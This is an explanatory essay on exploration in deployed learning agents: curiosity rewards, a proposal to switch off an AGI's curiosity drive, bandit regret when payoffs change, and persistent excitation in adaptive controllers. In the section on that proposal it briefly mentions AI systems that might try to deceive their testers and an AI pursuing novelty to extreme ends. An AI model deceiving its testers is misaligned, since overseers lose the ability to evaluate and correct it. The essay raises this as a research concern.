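# What a deployed learning agent loses if it stops exploring

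## What it means for a mature agent to stop exploring

In machine learning, an agent is a system that chooses actions, observes what follows and receives a score, called the reward, for the results. An agent explores when it chooses an action for the information it yields rather than for its expected immediate reward. If it never explores, it may settle early on a poor way of doing its task and miss a better one, but if it explores all the time, it spends much of its effort on actions it already has good reason to think are worse. Researchers have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly as a problem of training. It is less clear how a competent agent should handle it after deployment.

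Some AI safety researchers would partly address this by giving the agent an extra reward for curiosity early in its learning and removing that reward once the agent is competent. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agent can no longer do afterwards.

Suppose a robot carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action, which here is mostly a route. Its reward might be ten points for each delivery, minus half a point for each minute the trip takes. Its world model is what it has learned about the building, such as which corridors connect, how long the lift takes and when kitchen trolleys block the basement. In most modern agents, the policy and the world model are stored in neural networks, and learning means changing the networks' weights, the adjustable numbers inside them. Deployment begins when the hospital starts using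 the trained robot for deliveries. The robot explores when it tries an unfamiliar service lift to find out how fast it is. It is a greedy agent if it always takes the route it currently rates fastest.

### The curiosity reward

A robot that starts from nothing earns no points until it first reaches a ward, and random wandering may never take it there. The usual remedy is to pay it for something that is available from the first minute, namely surprise:

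R(t) = r(t) + β · e(t)

Here r(t) is the task reward at time t, e(t) is the error in the agent's prediction of its next observation, and β sets the weight of surprise relative to the task. The second term is the curiosity reward. If β is 0.1, a new corridor that produces a prediction error of 20 on the first visit earns the robot 2 points. By the fiftieth visit, the world model has improved, the error has fallen to 1, and the same corridor earns 0.1 points. The curiosity reward shrinks as the robot learns what there is to learn in a place, which pushes it on to the next unfamiliar one.

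In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of a curiosity reward early in learning. They put an agent in a nine-room maze from the video game Doom, where the only other reward was one point for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, it scored 0% without the curiosity reward and 100% with it. From 350 steps away, the agent without the curiosity reward never succeeded, and the curious one got a perfect score in 66% of runs (presumably two out of three, since each method had three runs). The samples are tiny, but the gap is large. Agents given random noise in place of the curiosity signal never reached the vest, so the benefit did not come from extra reward as such.

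In many games, the curiosity reward can stand in for the task's own reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 standard environments and found that seeking surprise often raised the game's own score. Pathak and colleagues suggest a likely reason, based on their experiments with Super Mario Bros. A player who dies sees only a small part of the game, which soon becomes familiar, so an agent that seeks surprise has to learn to dodge enemies.

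The method's weakness is that prediction error does not distinguish what the agent has yet to learn from what cannot be learned. A television screen showing white noise stays surprising forever, as do leaves moving in a breeze. Pathak and colleagues partly solved this by training a second network to infer which action the agent had taken between two video frames, and measuring surprise only in the features that network used. This mostly excludes things that neither respond to the agent nor affect it. Their agent still solved the maze from 270 steps away when white noise covered 40% of its view, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse. Burda and colleagues nevertheless report limits wherever outcomes are random. An agent that has already learned its task faces this problem continually, because the learnable surprises run out and only noise is still rewarded.

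Engineers already turn off the curiosity reward to improve performance. Liu, Gu and Liu (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with world model*, used the formula above and let β decay to zero during training, so that the agent would explore early and concentrate on the task later. *Never Give Up* (2020) used a curiosity reward that does not fade, so a policy trained on it would always be partly driven by it. The paper's solution was to train a family of policies side by side, each with its own β, from a maximum down to zero. The policy with β at zero optimizes only the task reward, while the others keep exploring.

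### Three switches

A developer who wants an agent to "stop exploring" might mean removing its curiosity reward, ending its exploratory behaviour, or freezing the agent, which means no longer updating its weights. These changes often happen together in practice, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one to another, but each can happen while exploration or learning continues in some other form.

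In Liu and colleagues' agent, only the curiosity reward stops when β reaches zero. The underlying algorithm still gives a separate bonus for policy entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choice of action is, so the agent keeps trying things and its weights keep changing. Cruder methods explore without any special reward. An "epsilon-greedy" agent, for example, takes its best-rated action most of the time and a random one now and then.

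An agent can also stop exploring while still learning. For example, the hospital robot might always take its best-rated route and still record how long each trip takes and adjust its estimates. It would notice if its usual corridor got slower, but it would learn nothing about the corridors it never enters.

The Mario experiments by Pathak and colleagues show more clearly that an agent can explore with its weights frozen, and can stop exploring while a curiosity reward is still training it. The team trained an agent on Level 1 with curiosity as its only reward, then ran the policy on Level 3 without further training. With the weights frozen, the curiosity reward could no longer affect the agent, since a reward acts on such an agent only by changing its weights. The agent still explored, covering an average distance of 319, against 42 for an agent trained from scratch on Level 3 for five million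 iterations. When the team resumed training on Level 3, again with only the curiosity reward, the distance fell to 97.5. The agent could not get past one point in the level, and everything before that point was familiar and earned almost no reward. With so little reward, the policy slowly deteriorated, which Pathak and colleagues compare to boredom.

| Agent | Curiosity reward | Exploratory behaviour | Weight updates |
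|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' agent, late in training | off | on, through the entropy bonus | on |
| Hospital robot that always takes its best-rated route and times it | off | off | on |
| Pathak and colleagues' Mario agent, run unchanged on Level 3 | no effect | on | off |
| The same Mario agent, trained further on Level 3 | on, but paying almost nothing | fading | on |

The frozen Mario agent covered a distance of only 32 on Level 2, which takes place at night and looks quite different from Level 1. Further training with the curiosity reward raised that to 466. So a habit of exploring can outlast both the reward that created it and the end of learning, as it also can in some frozen language models, but in this experiment it carried over only to surroundings that looked like the old ones.

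### The proposal to switch the reward off

In *The technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2022) argues that once an AI is intelligent enough, developers can probably turn off its curiosity drive without harming its capabilities. The essay is part of a series on "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn by roughly the same principles as the human brain. Most of the system would learn from scratch, but programmers would write by hand the small part that supplies the rewards.

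Byrnes thinks a learning agent needs curiosity early on, to bootstrap its learning. At the start it has learned nothing about the world or itself, including that information is useful, so the hand-written reward has to push it to explore. Years later, the same agent, now knowledgeable and capable, might be working on a better solar cell. It still reads, runs tests and follows up odd results, because it has learned from experience that this is how people and machines develop better solar cells. This is instrumental exploration, in which the agent seeks information to serve another goal. Byrnes compares it to reading a very dull book because it will help with a project you care about. Curiosity doesn't help there, since almost anything else would be more interesting.

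The reason to turn the reward off is that it may leave the agent valuing novelty for its own sake. Byrnes's extreme example is an AI that covers the Earth with supercomputers to compute more digits of π.

Byrnes thinks turning the drive off "should eventually help" capability too, but is less sure when to do it. Programmers might wait too long, and they may be able to find the right moment only by trial and error. Trial and error is awkward with systems that might by then be trying to deceive their testers, and Byrnes admits to having no great answer.

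Byrnes proposes removing only the AI's curiosity reward. The AI would keep learning throughout its life and keep revising its estimates of which plans are good, as some developers think every deployed agent should. Evidence that frozen agents do badly therefore doesn't count directly against the proposal. But the proposal relies on exploratory behaviour continuing without the reward, so evidence that learning agents drift into greedy behaviour does count directly against it.

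### Curious behaviour without curiosity

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, defends the general principle behind the bet in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. Soares argues that people use the word "curiosity" for something humans enjoy and value in itself, for the evolved drive that makes them investigate, and for the investigative behaviours that help in working out how the world operates. An AI that achieves difficult things will need the behaviours. It will have to notice when it is surprised or confused and keep its attention there until it has an explanation. It does not follow that it needs the drive or the enjoyment. Soares compares this to survival. A robot that has to fetch coffee can reject plans that end with it under a truck because no coffee would arrive, without fearing death.

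One commenter on Soares's essay accepted that a superintelligent mind could produce curious behaviour by planning, but asked how it would become superintelligent. Curiosity drives let a learner improve its skills through free play, so the commenter expects powerful AI systems to have them unless someone deliberately leaves them out. This is a good objection to building an AI that never has a curiosity drive, but it is compatible with Byrnes's view that the drive should be present early and removed late.

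*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how an agent without curiosity would decide what to investigate. It would estimate how much better its later choices would be if it knew the answer, a quantity known as the value of information.

The hospital robot's usual route takes 10 minutes. The robot has never used the service lift, and it estimates a 30% chance that the lift route takes 6 minutes and a 70% chance that it takes 14. A trial would take 11.6 minutes on average, so a greedy robot never tries the lift. But if the lift turns out to be fast, the robot saves 4 minutes on every later trip, an expected saving of 1.2 minutes each. The trial takes an average of 1.6 minutes longer than the usual route, so the robot can expect to save time overall if it has at least two more trips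 to make afterwards, even without a reward for novelty.

An agent that explores only when a calculation favours it might miss discoveries that no calculation would have pointed to, such as treasure found by digging at an odd patch of earth for no reason. The supplement replies that an AI could study past cases and form the general idea of information that turns out valuable for reasons nobody could foresee. It could then decide how much effort to put into looking for such information. For example, it might always check a strange squawking in the bathroom, but check discoloured ground only when that takes little effort. An AI that began with a curiosity drive might choose to replace it with such a calculation, which would waste less time on useless puzzles. In a footnote, the supplement allows that early reward for random exploration might leave an AI with instincts of its own about what to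 investigate. Switching the reward off would then not remove those instincts.

These arguments concern what a mind could do, but whether a particular agent will do it depends on how it learned. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the essayist Gwern Branwen treats curiosity as something that emerges when it is useful and disappears when it is not. For curiosity to be useful, the surroundings must contain novelty that the agent could not have prepared for, but not so much that nothing it learns stays useful. The agent must also be able to act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of exploring. If any of these conditions is missing, curiosity will not develop, so an agent that can solve its training environment without exploring will not learn to explore.

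Byrnes's story about the solar cell therefore depends on the mature inventor having learned from experience to seek information. A robot trained in a simulated hospital where nothing ever changed has had no such experience, so it has no learned habit of checking to take over when the curiosity reward stops.

Gwern also doubts that each individual agent needs to explore at all. Kittens play because a cat cannot copy an adult brain into its young, but a developer can copy a trained network into a new robot in moments. Recorded data from humans may already contain the needed mistakes and experiments. Training in simulations with randomly varied settings can produce a network that adjusts to a new robot body within seconds. A large fleet can also pool its experience, so a thousand hospital robots will between them run into most situations by accident. Gwern suggests that a fleet may do best if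 its robots are the opposite of curious, each committing to one hypothesis about the world until it succeeds or fails, after which a shared master model learns from the result. Such a scheme moves exploration from the agent to the fleet. It works only while somebody keeps updating the master model, so a developer who relies on it cannot permanently stop the weight updates.

### What the proposal takes for granted

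The value-of-information calculation depends on the robot's estimate of what it might find. If the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that the lift is fast, it can expect to make up the time spent on a trial after two trips. If it thinks the chance is 1%, that takes 98 trips. If it once timed the lift at 14 minutes and has since treated that time as certain, it will assign no value to another trial and never test the lift again, however many trips remain.

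A mature agent is right to stop exploring if its world stays the same. In the supplement's textbook example, an agent facing a row of levers that pay out different amounts should try a number of them, then pull the best one until time runs out. In a nonstationary environment, where the rules or payoffs change over time, this plan is right only if the agent also has a good idea of how quickly its knowledge goes out of date.

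Someone put a version of this worry to Byrnes, arguing that situations change and that an AI without curiosity might fail to update its decisions. Byrnes answered that a chess program needs no built-in drive to protect its queen, because it learns from play when the queen is worth protecting. In the same way, if a human observer could see that an AI was not updating enough, a sufficiently smart AI would see it too and correct the fault. This is persuasive when the AI can observe the failure. If deliveries start to arrive late, the robot has evidence that its map is wrong. But if the hospital repairs the slow lift while the robot is using the ramp, the robot's deliveries still arrive exactly when it predicted, and it has no evidence that a faster route now exists.

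So the proposal assumes that the agent can tell when its knowledge is out of date. The supplement comes closest to addressing this problem, since it describes an AI that explores at random because it has learned from experience that doing so helps. But an agent learns this only if past unexpected changes were both frequent and worth finding.

If the assumption fails, the most direct harm is that the agent's world model goes out of date. A second, suspected harm is loss of plasticity, in which a network that trains for a long time may become worse at learning anything new. The third is poor handling of unfamiliar situations, as when the frozen Mario agent reached its first night-time level.

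The size of these losses also affects whether anyone would accept them. If Byrnes is right that a mature agent does better without the drive, a developer loses nothing by removing it. If the agent does noticeably worse, a rival can keep the drive on and sell a more capable product. Byrnes sees the same danger in a different precaution, building AI systems with no preferences about the future, and expects any firm that took it to be "hopelessly outcompeted" by a less careful company.

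## A choice between two options when one changes unseen

The bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), is the simplest setting for measuring what a greedy agent loses. As with the row of levers described earlier, the agent doesn't know the payoffs. It plays one machine per round and sees only what that machine pays. It has no building to map, and its choices don't affect later payoffs, so any loss comes from choosing badly among the machines.

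Researchers score a strategy by its regret, the gap between its expected earnings and those of a player who always knows which option is best:

Regret(T) = sum over rounds t = 1 to T of [μ*(t) − μ(t)]

Here μ*(t) is the average payoff of the best option in round t, and μ(t) is the average payoff of the option the agent chose. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If it grows in proportion to T (linear regret), the agent keeps losing at the same average rate for as long as it runs.

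### When the payoffs are fixed

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which exploration ends after one step. An agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the coin it tosses lands heads. It knows that coin 1 lands heads 80% of the time and that coin 2 lands heads either always or never, with equal chances. The first toss of coin 2 has an expected reward of 0.5, which is 0.3 less than coin 1's. But half the time the agent finds a coin that yields 0.2 more on every later toss, so trying coin 2 is worthwhile on average if more than three tosses follow. After trying it once, the agent has nothing left to learn. With noisier coins it would need more tosses, but exploration would still fade as its estimates settled.

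A greedy agent can also settle too early. Suppose one machine pays 1 with probability 0.9, another pays 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise each pays 0. The agent tries each machine once and from then on plays the one with the higher average. There is a 5% chance that the better machine pays 0 on its trial and the worse one pays 1. The better machine's average is then 0, and the other's can fall but never reach 0, so the agent never tries the better machine again. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) gives the general rule that, when payoffs are 0 or 1 and at least one option pays on its first trial, a purely greedy agent chooses only among the options that did so forever after.

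*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports that greedy agents typically have some chance of failing permanently in ordinary bandit problems. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) finds that they reliably succeed only if the problem is "self-identifiable", which roughly means that playing a poor option for long enough shows that it is poor. Almost any reasonable algorithm does well on such problems.

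Bad luck early in learning causes these failures, and a curiosity reward would prevent many of them even if it were removed late in learning. A mature agent can fail differently, because its estimates may have been correct when it stopped exploring and become wrong afterwards.

### When one option changes

Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives 1 in its good state and 0 in its bad state, and it switches state with probability q at each step. The agent sees B's state only by playing B.

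One agent plays B until it gives a reward of 0, then moves to A and stays there, earning 0.5 per step forever. A second agent also moves to A after a failure, but it tries B again n steps later. If B gives a reward, the agent stays with it until the next failure.

The second agent's average payoff depends on p, the chance that B is good n steps after it paid 0. This chance starts at 0 and moves towards one half, and each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 2q. So:

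p = (1 − (1 − 2q)^n) / 2

Now take one cycle, from just after a failure up to and including the next one. The agent first spends n − 1 steps on A, earning (n − 1)/2. Then it tries B. With probability 1 − p, B pays 0 and the cycle ends. With probability p, B pays 1 and keeps paying for 1/q steps on average, after which the agent gets its next 0. An average cycle therefore has n − 1 steps that pay 0.5, p/q steps that pay 1, and one step that pays 0. Dividing the earnings by the length gives:

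average payoff = ((n − 1)/2 + p/q) / (n + p/q) = 0.5 + (p/q − 1) / (2(n + p/q))

Each winning step earns 0.5 more than A would have, and the one failure earns 0.5 less. Retrying therefore beats quitting when a retry produces more than one winning step on average, that is, when p/q is greater than 1. The table uses the best value of n for each rate of change.

| Chance q that B switches, per step | Steps n before a retry | Chance p that the retry pays | Average payoff when retrying | Average payoff after quitting |
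|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 45 | 0.043 | 0.739 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 0.123 | 0.715 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.336 | 0.641 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.468 | 0.561 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | any | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that could always observe B's state would average 0.75, because B is good half the time. At q = 0.01, retrying recovers 86% of what the quitting agent loses, even though seven out of eight retries fail.

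Quitting loses little if change is rare relative to the length of the deployment, because B will probably stay bad until the end. The averages don't show this because they describe an endless run, where quitting looks worst when change is slow. If q is 0.001 and the agent has 100 steps left after B's failure, it can earn 50 from A, and even a player who always knew B's state could expect only about 2.4 more. Over 100,000 steps, quitting earns 50,000 and retrying about 73,900.

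The agent also loses nothing by stopping when q is 0.5, because B's state at one step is then unrelated to its state at the next. It loses nothing by retrying B in this row either, but only because B's long-run average happens to equal A's payoff. If A paid 0.8, an agent that retried B every five steps would average 0.70, less than the 0.8 it would get by staying with A.

Knowing that B changes is not enough to make a greedy agent retry it. Even if the agent knew q exactly, its estimate of B's payoff would rise from 0 towards 0.5 over time but never exceed 0.5, so A would always look at least as good. A retry is worthwhile only for what it reveals about B's payoff in later steps, and a greedy agent ignores later steps. If A's payoff were 0.4 and q were 0.01, the same agent would return to B after 80 steps, because its estimate of B's payoff would then exceed 0.4.

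An agent that planned ahead could work out the second agent's rule from the value of information, without a curiosity reward, as Byrnes and Soares expect a capable AI to do. It would need a reasonable estimate of q. Underestimating q lowers the average more than overestimating it does here. If B really switches with probability 0.1 but the agent assumes 0.001, it retries every 45 steps and averages 0.540 instead of a possible 0.641. If B really switches with probability 0.001 but the agent assumes 0.1, it retries every 5 steps and averages 0.699 instead of a possible 0.739. An agent that assumes B never changes averages 0.5 in both cases.

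### How long information lasts

Kumar and colleagues use "durability" to mean how long information stays useful. In the worked example, the evidence from one look at B is multiplied by 1 − 2q at each step, so half of it is gone after about 34 steps at q = 0.01 and after about 3 steps at q = 0.1.

Kumar and colleagues show why durability matters by changing their coin example so that a fresh coin may replace coin 2 before each toss. If this happens with probability 0.001, then just after coin 2 lands tails, its expected payoff is 0.0005, against 0.8 for coin 1. The best strategy still returns to coin 2 eventually, because a good coin would last 1,000 tosses on average before being replaced. If the probability is 0.999, the best strategy never chooses coin 2. An agent that doesn't know the probability has to learn how often the coin changes before it can decide how much to explore.

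They also ran a simulation with two options whose average payoffs drifted gradually, and compared two agents over 200 steps. One used Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with the probability the agent assigns to it being the best. The other used "predictive sampling", which explores less when the information gained would soon be out of date. The predictive sampling agent chose the option with the higher estimated payoff more often and earned more, and its lead was largest where information went out of date fastest. Both agents knew the statistics of the drift in advance, so the simulation didn't test how hard it is to estimate how quickly information goes out of date.

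*Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (Song, Russo and Pacchiano, 2026) gives an extreme case in which two options' success rates are redrawn at random every round, as either 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.4. Nothing the agent sees in one round helps it in the next. Always playing the first option earns an average of 0.35 per round. Thompson sampling splits its choices evenly and earns 0.325. A more elaborate method, which weighs each option's expected loss against what it would reveal about the current best option, earns 0.3294. Exploration here lowers the average reward by 6–7% and brings no later benefit.

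The algorithm that Song and colleagues propose explores only to learn which options will be best in later rounds, so it doesn't explore at all in this example. In another example, it plays a poor option to gain that information. There are six options, and their payoffs change once, halfway through 100 rounds. Before the change, the sixth option is never the best, but its average payoff indicates which option will be best afterwards. The algorithm spends some early rounds on the sixth option, so it takes longer than competing algorithms to find the best option of the first half, but it then finds the best option of the second half almost immediately. It did better overall than a version that maximized only immediate reward. But Song and colleagues gave it a correct statistical model of how the environment would change, which a deployed agent would rarely have.

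Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, separate the benefit of looking from its downside. Their decision maker has to predict a changing state on a set date, such as which sector a submarine will be in. At each earlier step, they guess the current state and learn whether they were right. If the states are independent from step to step, tracking doesn't improve the final prediction. If there are only two possible states, as with option B, each guess reveals the current state, so only the latest observation matters. More generally, when the system starts in its long-run balance, tracking for longer never hurts, but the extra benefit shrinks geometrically.

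Outside that balance, the decision maker can be worse off at a later date despite the extra observations. In one two-state example, the best prediction is right with probability 0.667 before any observation, 0.611 after one, and closer to 0.6 after more. Accuracy falls because the state becomes less predictable faster than the observations can make up for. Observing doesn't reduce the payoff in this model, but in a bandit problem it can, so the information has to stay useful long enough to make up for the loss.

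### Limited change and linear regret

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, calculated how well any strategy can do when the total amount of change is limited. They add up, over all rounds, the largest change in any option's average payoff, and require the sum to stay within a "variation budget" V. With K options and T rounds, the worst-case regret of every strategy is at least of the order

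(K · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

and they constructed a strategy that comes within a factor logarithmic in K of this bound. If V stays fixed and the run becomes a thousand times longer, the bound rises only a hundredfold, so the loss per round can fall to a tenth.

The exponents come from the time it takes to detect a change. Leaving K aside, suppose payoffs stay fixed for blocks of D rounds, and in each block one randomly chosen option is better than the rest by ε. An agent needs on the order of 1/ε² trials to detect a difference of this size, so if ε is about 1/√D, it can't reliably find the better option before the block ends. It loses about ε per round, or T/√D in total. Each of the T/D block changes uses about ε of the budget V, so V is about T/D^(3/2). Substituting for D gives a total loss of about V^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

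An agent that has stopped exploring can have linear regret after a single change. If B becomes permanently good after the agent stops exploring, the change uses only 1 unit of the budget, but the agent loses 0.5 in every later round.

In the worked example, however, B keeps switching, so total change grows in proportion to T. Besbes and colleagues show that every strategy's worst-case regret then grows linearly with T. Exploration can still reduce the rate of loss. Compared with a player who always knows B's state and averages 0.75 per step, the quitting agent loses 0.25 per step. The retrying agent loses 0.035 at q = 0.01, 0.109 at q = 0.1, and the same 0.25 at q = 0.5.

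An agent can keep exploring by limiting its memory. It can start afresh at intervals, use only a sliding window of recent observations, or give older observations less weight. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that all three methods achieve the best possible order of regret for a given variation budget. Each builds on a strategy that rates an option by its average payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty. As old observations of a neglected option are dropped or lose weight, its bonus grows and the agent tries it again. The bonus affects only the agent's choice, not its reward, so the agent explores without a curiosity reward.

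In *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to neural networks. They had in mind a single deployed machine that changes through wear. Their method pulls the agent's value estimates for randomly chosen situations towards a baseline, so that estimates fade for situations the agent no longer visits. In six changing environments, including one where a car's engine gradually weakens, this improved on the unmodified algorithms. One of those algorithms, a deep Q-network, failed to adapt, probably because its schedule for random actions wasn't designed for a changing world. The results are weaker evidence about exploration, because a neutral baseline mainly removes outdated estimates. Only an optimistic baseline draws the agent back to neglected situations, and Störck and colleagues tested its effect on exploration in environments that did not change.

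Kumar and colleagues tested an optimistic boost in a changing environment. At every step, their agent slightly raised its estimates for all actions, so that an action it had not taken for a while eventually looked best. The faster the environment changed, the larger the best boost was. They argue that phasing out the boost would make an agent settle too early and do badly in the long run, and their general advice is to "never stop exploring". But they score agents by average reward over an infinite future, so rewards in any finite period don't affect the score. A developer who plans to replace an agent after a year can reasonably give the advice less weight.

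### When varied circumstances do the exploring

The main defence of greedy agents is that varying conditions may lead them to try both options without deliberate exploration. The hospital robot might find that a heavy load slows it on the ramp and that visiting hours slow the lift. If it always takes the route it expects to be faster for the current trip, it will use the ramp for some deliveries and the lift for others, and so learn about both.

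Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) prove a version of this in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*. In a contextual bandit problem, the agent sees a list of numbers X describing the circumstances before each choice. The average payoff of option i is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the agent has to learn the weights. They assume that there are two options with fixed weights, that each round's circumstances are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that this distribution satisfies a condition they call covariate diversity, along with some routine technical assumptions. Under these assumptions, a greedy agent's regret grows only with the logarithm of T, the slowest rate any algorithm can achieve here.

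Covariate diversity requires a positive number λ such that, for every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]

is at least λ. The vector u stands for the difference between the agent's current estimates for the two options, and the term in braces picks out the circumstances in which one option looks at least as good as the other. The condition means that, however wrong the estimates are, those circumstances come up regularly and vary in every direction. The greedy agent therefore keeps choosing both options, in situations varied enough to correct its estimates of each.

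The condition fails if an option can have the same advantage in all circumstances. If the robot wrongly believes that the lift adds ten minutes to every trip, no load or time of day will make the lift look faster. The choice between A and B is the extreme case, because no circumstances vary. With more than two options, one of them may never look best. Bastani and colleagues show that a greedy agent still has some chance of learning the right policy when the condition fails. The chance is higher with less noise, fewer options, more initial samples and larger differences between good and bad options. But if the agent doesn't learn that policy, its regret can be linear, which makes its average regret linear too.

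The theorem also requires fixed weights, so it doesn't directly cover an option that changes unseen. But part of the proof would still hold after a change, because the agent chooses based on the circumstances and its own estimates, and the guaranteed minimum for how often it chooses each option holds whatever the true payoffs are. In varied enough circumstances, a greedy agent would therefore keep collecting new data on both options. To adapt to the change, it would also have to discount its old data, which the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues does not do.

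Greedy choice often works well in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which a greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400. The datasets are static, however, so the comparison supports greedy choice in varied circumstances but gives little evidence about changing payoffs.

Bastani and colleagues also propose a compromise, "Greedy-First", which begins greedily and keeps checking whether each option has supplied enough varied data. If one hasn't, it switches to a standard method that explores. This check could help the hospital robot discover the lift repair, because the robot can tell that it hasn't used the lift for months. The amount of data that Greedy-First requires grows with time, so an option the agent has abandoned will eventually fail the check. The method it switches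 to was designed for fixed payoffs, so if payoffs change, the developer would have to replace it with one that also forgets old data.

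## Adaptive controllers that receive too little variation

In the bandit problem, an agent's estimate of an option goes out of date because the agent stops choosing it. Control engineers have known since the 1980s that something similar can happen to a controller in constant use.

An adaptive controller steers a machine, called the plant, while estimating the plant's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The controller uses these estimates to choose its next input, so it can adjust to wear or a new load without an engineer retuning it.

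Suppose the hospital robot needs a motor force of θ₁ + θ₂ × load to hold a steady speed. θ₁ is 20 newtons, due to friction in the wheel bearings, and θ₂ is 1 newton per kilogram, due to the tyres. The controller predicts the force for each trip, compares it with the actual force, and corrects its estimates of θ₁ and θ₂.

If the robot carries 10 kg on every trip, the force is always 30 newtons, so the controller can learn only the sum θ₁ + 10θ₂. Over a year, the bearings run in and the tyres soften, so θ₁ falls to 10 and θ₂ rises to 2. The force is still 30 newtons, as the controller predicts, so it doesn't change its estimates. Then someone loads 30 kg. The robot now needs 70 newtons, but the controller supplies 50, and the robot slows down.

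### Persistent excitation

Let w be the list of signals that multiply the parameters, here (1, load). Let θ* be the true parameters, θ the estimates and y the measured output. Then:

y = wᵀθ*

error = wᵀθ − y = wᵀ(θ − θ*)

The inputs are persistently exciting if they keep varying enough to reveal every parameter. Formally, there must be a window length T and a positive number δ such that, at every time t,

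∫ from t to t+T of w(τ) w(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ δ · I

where I is the identity matrix. This means that, for every vector v of length 1, the integral of (vᵀw)² over the window is at least δ. The vector v stands for a way in which the estimates could be wrong, and vᵀw is the prediction error that would result. So every possible mistake has to produce a noticeable error in every window. With a constant load of 10 kg, a mistake in the direction (10, −1) produces no error at all, and the condition fails. Alternating between 10 kg and 30 kg would satisfy it.

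The review *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) relates this condition to exploration in reinforcement learning. Here, exploration conflicts directly with the task, because a controller that holds a machine perfectly steady removes the variation it would learn from.

### A model that goes out of date without any error

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves how bad this can get when the plant changes slowly. The true parameters stay within a known range and move no faster than some limit μ, which can be as small as one likes. The estimator finds the right values when the inputs are persistently exciting, and it changes its estimates only in response to an error. With a single parameter between −1 and 1, the argument runs as follows:

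1. The input varies until the estimate settles at the true value, 1.
2. The input drops to 0. The output is now 0 whatever the parameter is, and so is the prediction. The error is 0, so the estimate stays at 1 while the true value drifts to −1.
3. The input returns to 1. The controller predicts an output of 1, the plant produces −1, and the error is 2, the full width of the range.
4. Varied inputs bring the estimate to −1, and the cycle can start again in the other direction. Errors of this size therefore never die out.

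If the parameter moves at 0.001 per second, step 2 takes 2,000 seconds. At a tenth of that speed it takes 20,000 seconds, and the error at the end is still 2. In general, the worst recurring error is the largest input multiplied by the width of the parameter range. When there are several parameters, this error can develop even with a nonzero input if the input has no component in the direction of the drift, as happened with the constant 10 kg load.

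The update rule ran throughout and would have responded to any error, but without variation in the input there was no error. This is a problem for Byrnes's reply that a sufficiently smart AI would see that it was failing to update, because a human watching the same errors would have seen nothing wrong either. A smarter controller could still detect that its inputs had stopped varying, since it can compute the integral above without the true parameters. That would show that its estimate of θ₂ was a year old, but not whether the estimate was wrong.

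Tsakalis's proof uses the worst-case drift and input, so it rules out any general guarantee but doesn't show how often real machines behave this way.

### Bursts

Engineers call these sudden large errors bursts. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, linked them to a lack of persistent excitation. They can occur even if the plant never changes, because the controller's parameter estimates can still drift.

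Hovd and Bitmead simulate a plant with two parameters, a and b, both equal to 0.7, in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*. Under a constant input, the data determine only the ratio b/(1 + a), about 0.41. The estimates quickly reach a pair of values with this ratio, and measurement noise then pushes them from one such pair to another. When a controller relies on the estimates, this drift is harmless until they approach values at which the plant would be impossible to control. The controller then makes a burst of violent moves, which is in effect unplanned exploration. The burst supplies the informative data that had been missing, so the estimates recover, and the drift begins again.

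Tsakalis also proves that arbitrarily small disturbances can cause full-size bursts. Suppose the true parameter is fixed at 1, the input is 0.005, and a disturbance adds −0.01 to the output. The output is then −0.005, which is what a plant with a parameter of −1 would produce without a disturbance, so the estimate moves to −1. When the input rises to 1, the error is about 2. A smaller disturbance would have the same effect with a smaller input.

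*On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems* (España and Praly, 1993) qualifies Anderson's account by noting that the constant input of 0.005 satisfies the formal definition of persistent excitation when there is only one parameter to find, but is too weak. España and Praly studied a simple controller that tries to hold a plant's output at a constant target while a constant disturbance acts on it. When the target and disturbance are both small, the outcome depends mostly on their ratio. If the target is larger than the disturbance, the system appears to settle down as intended. If it is smaller, bursts can occur, and if the two also have opposite signs, the bursts can continue indefinitely. España and Praly point out that a controller meant to keep a machine steady naturally works with both values close to zero, where the behaviour can change drastically.

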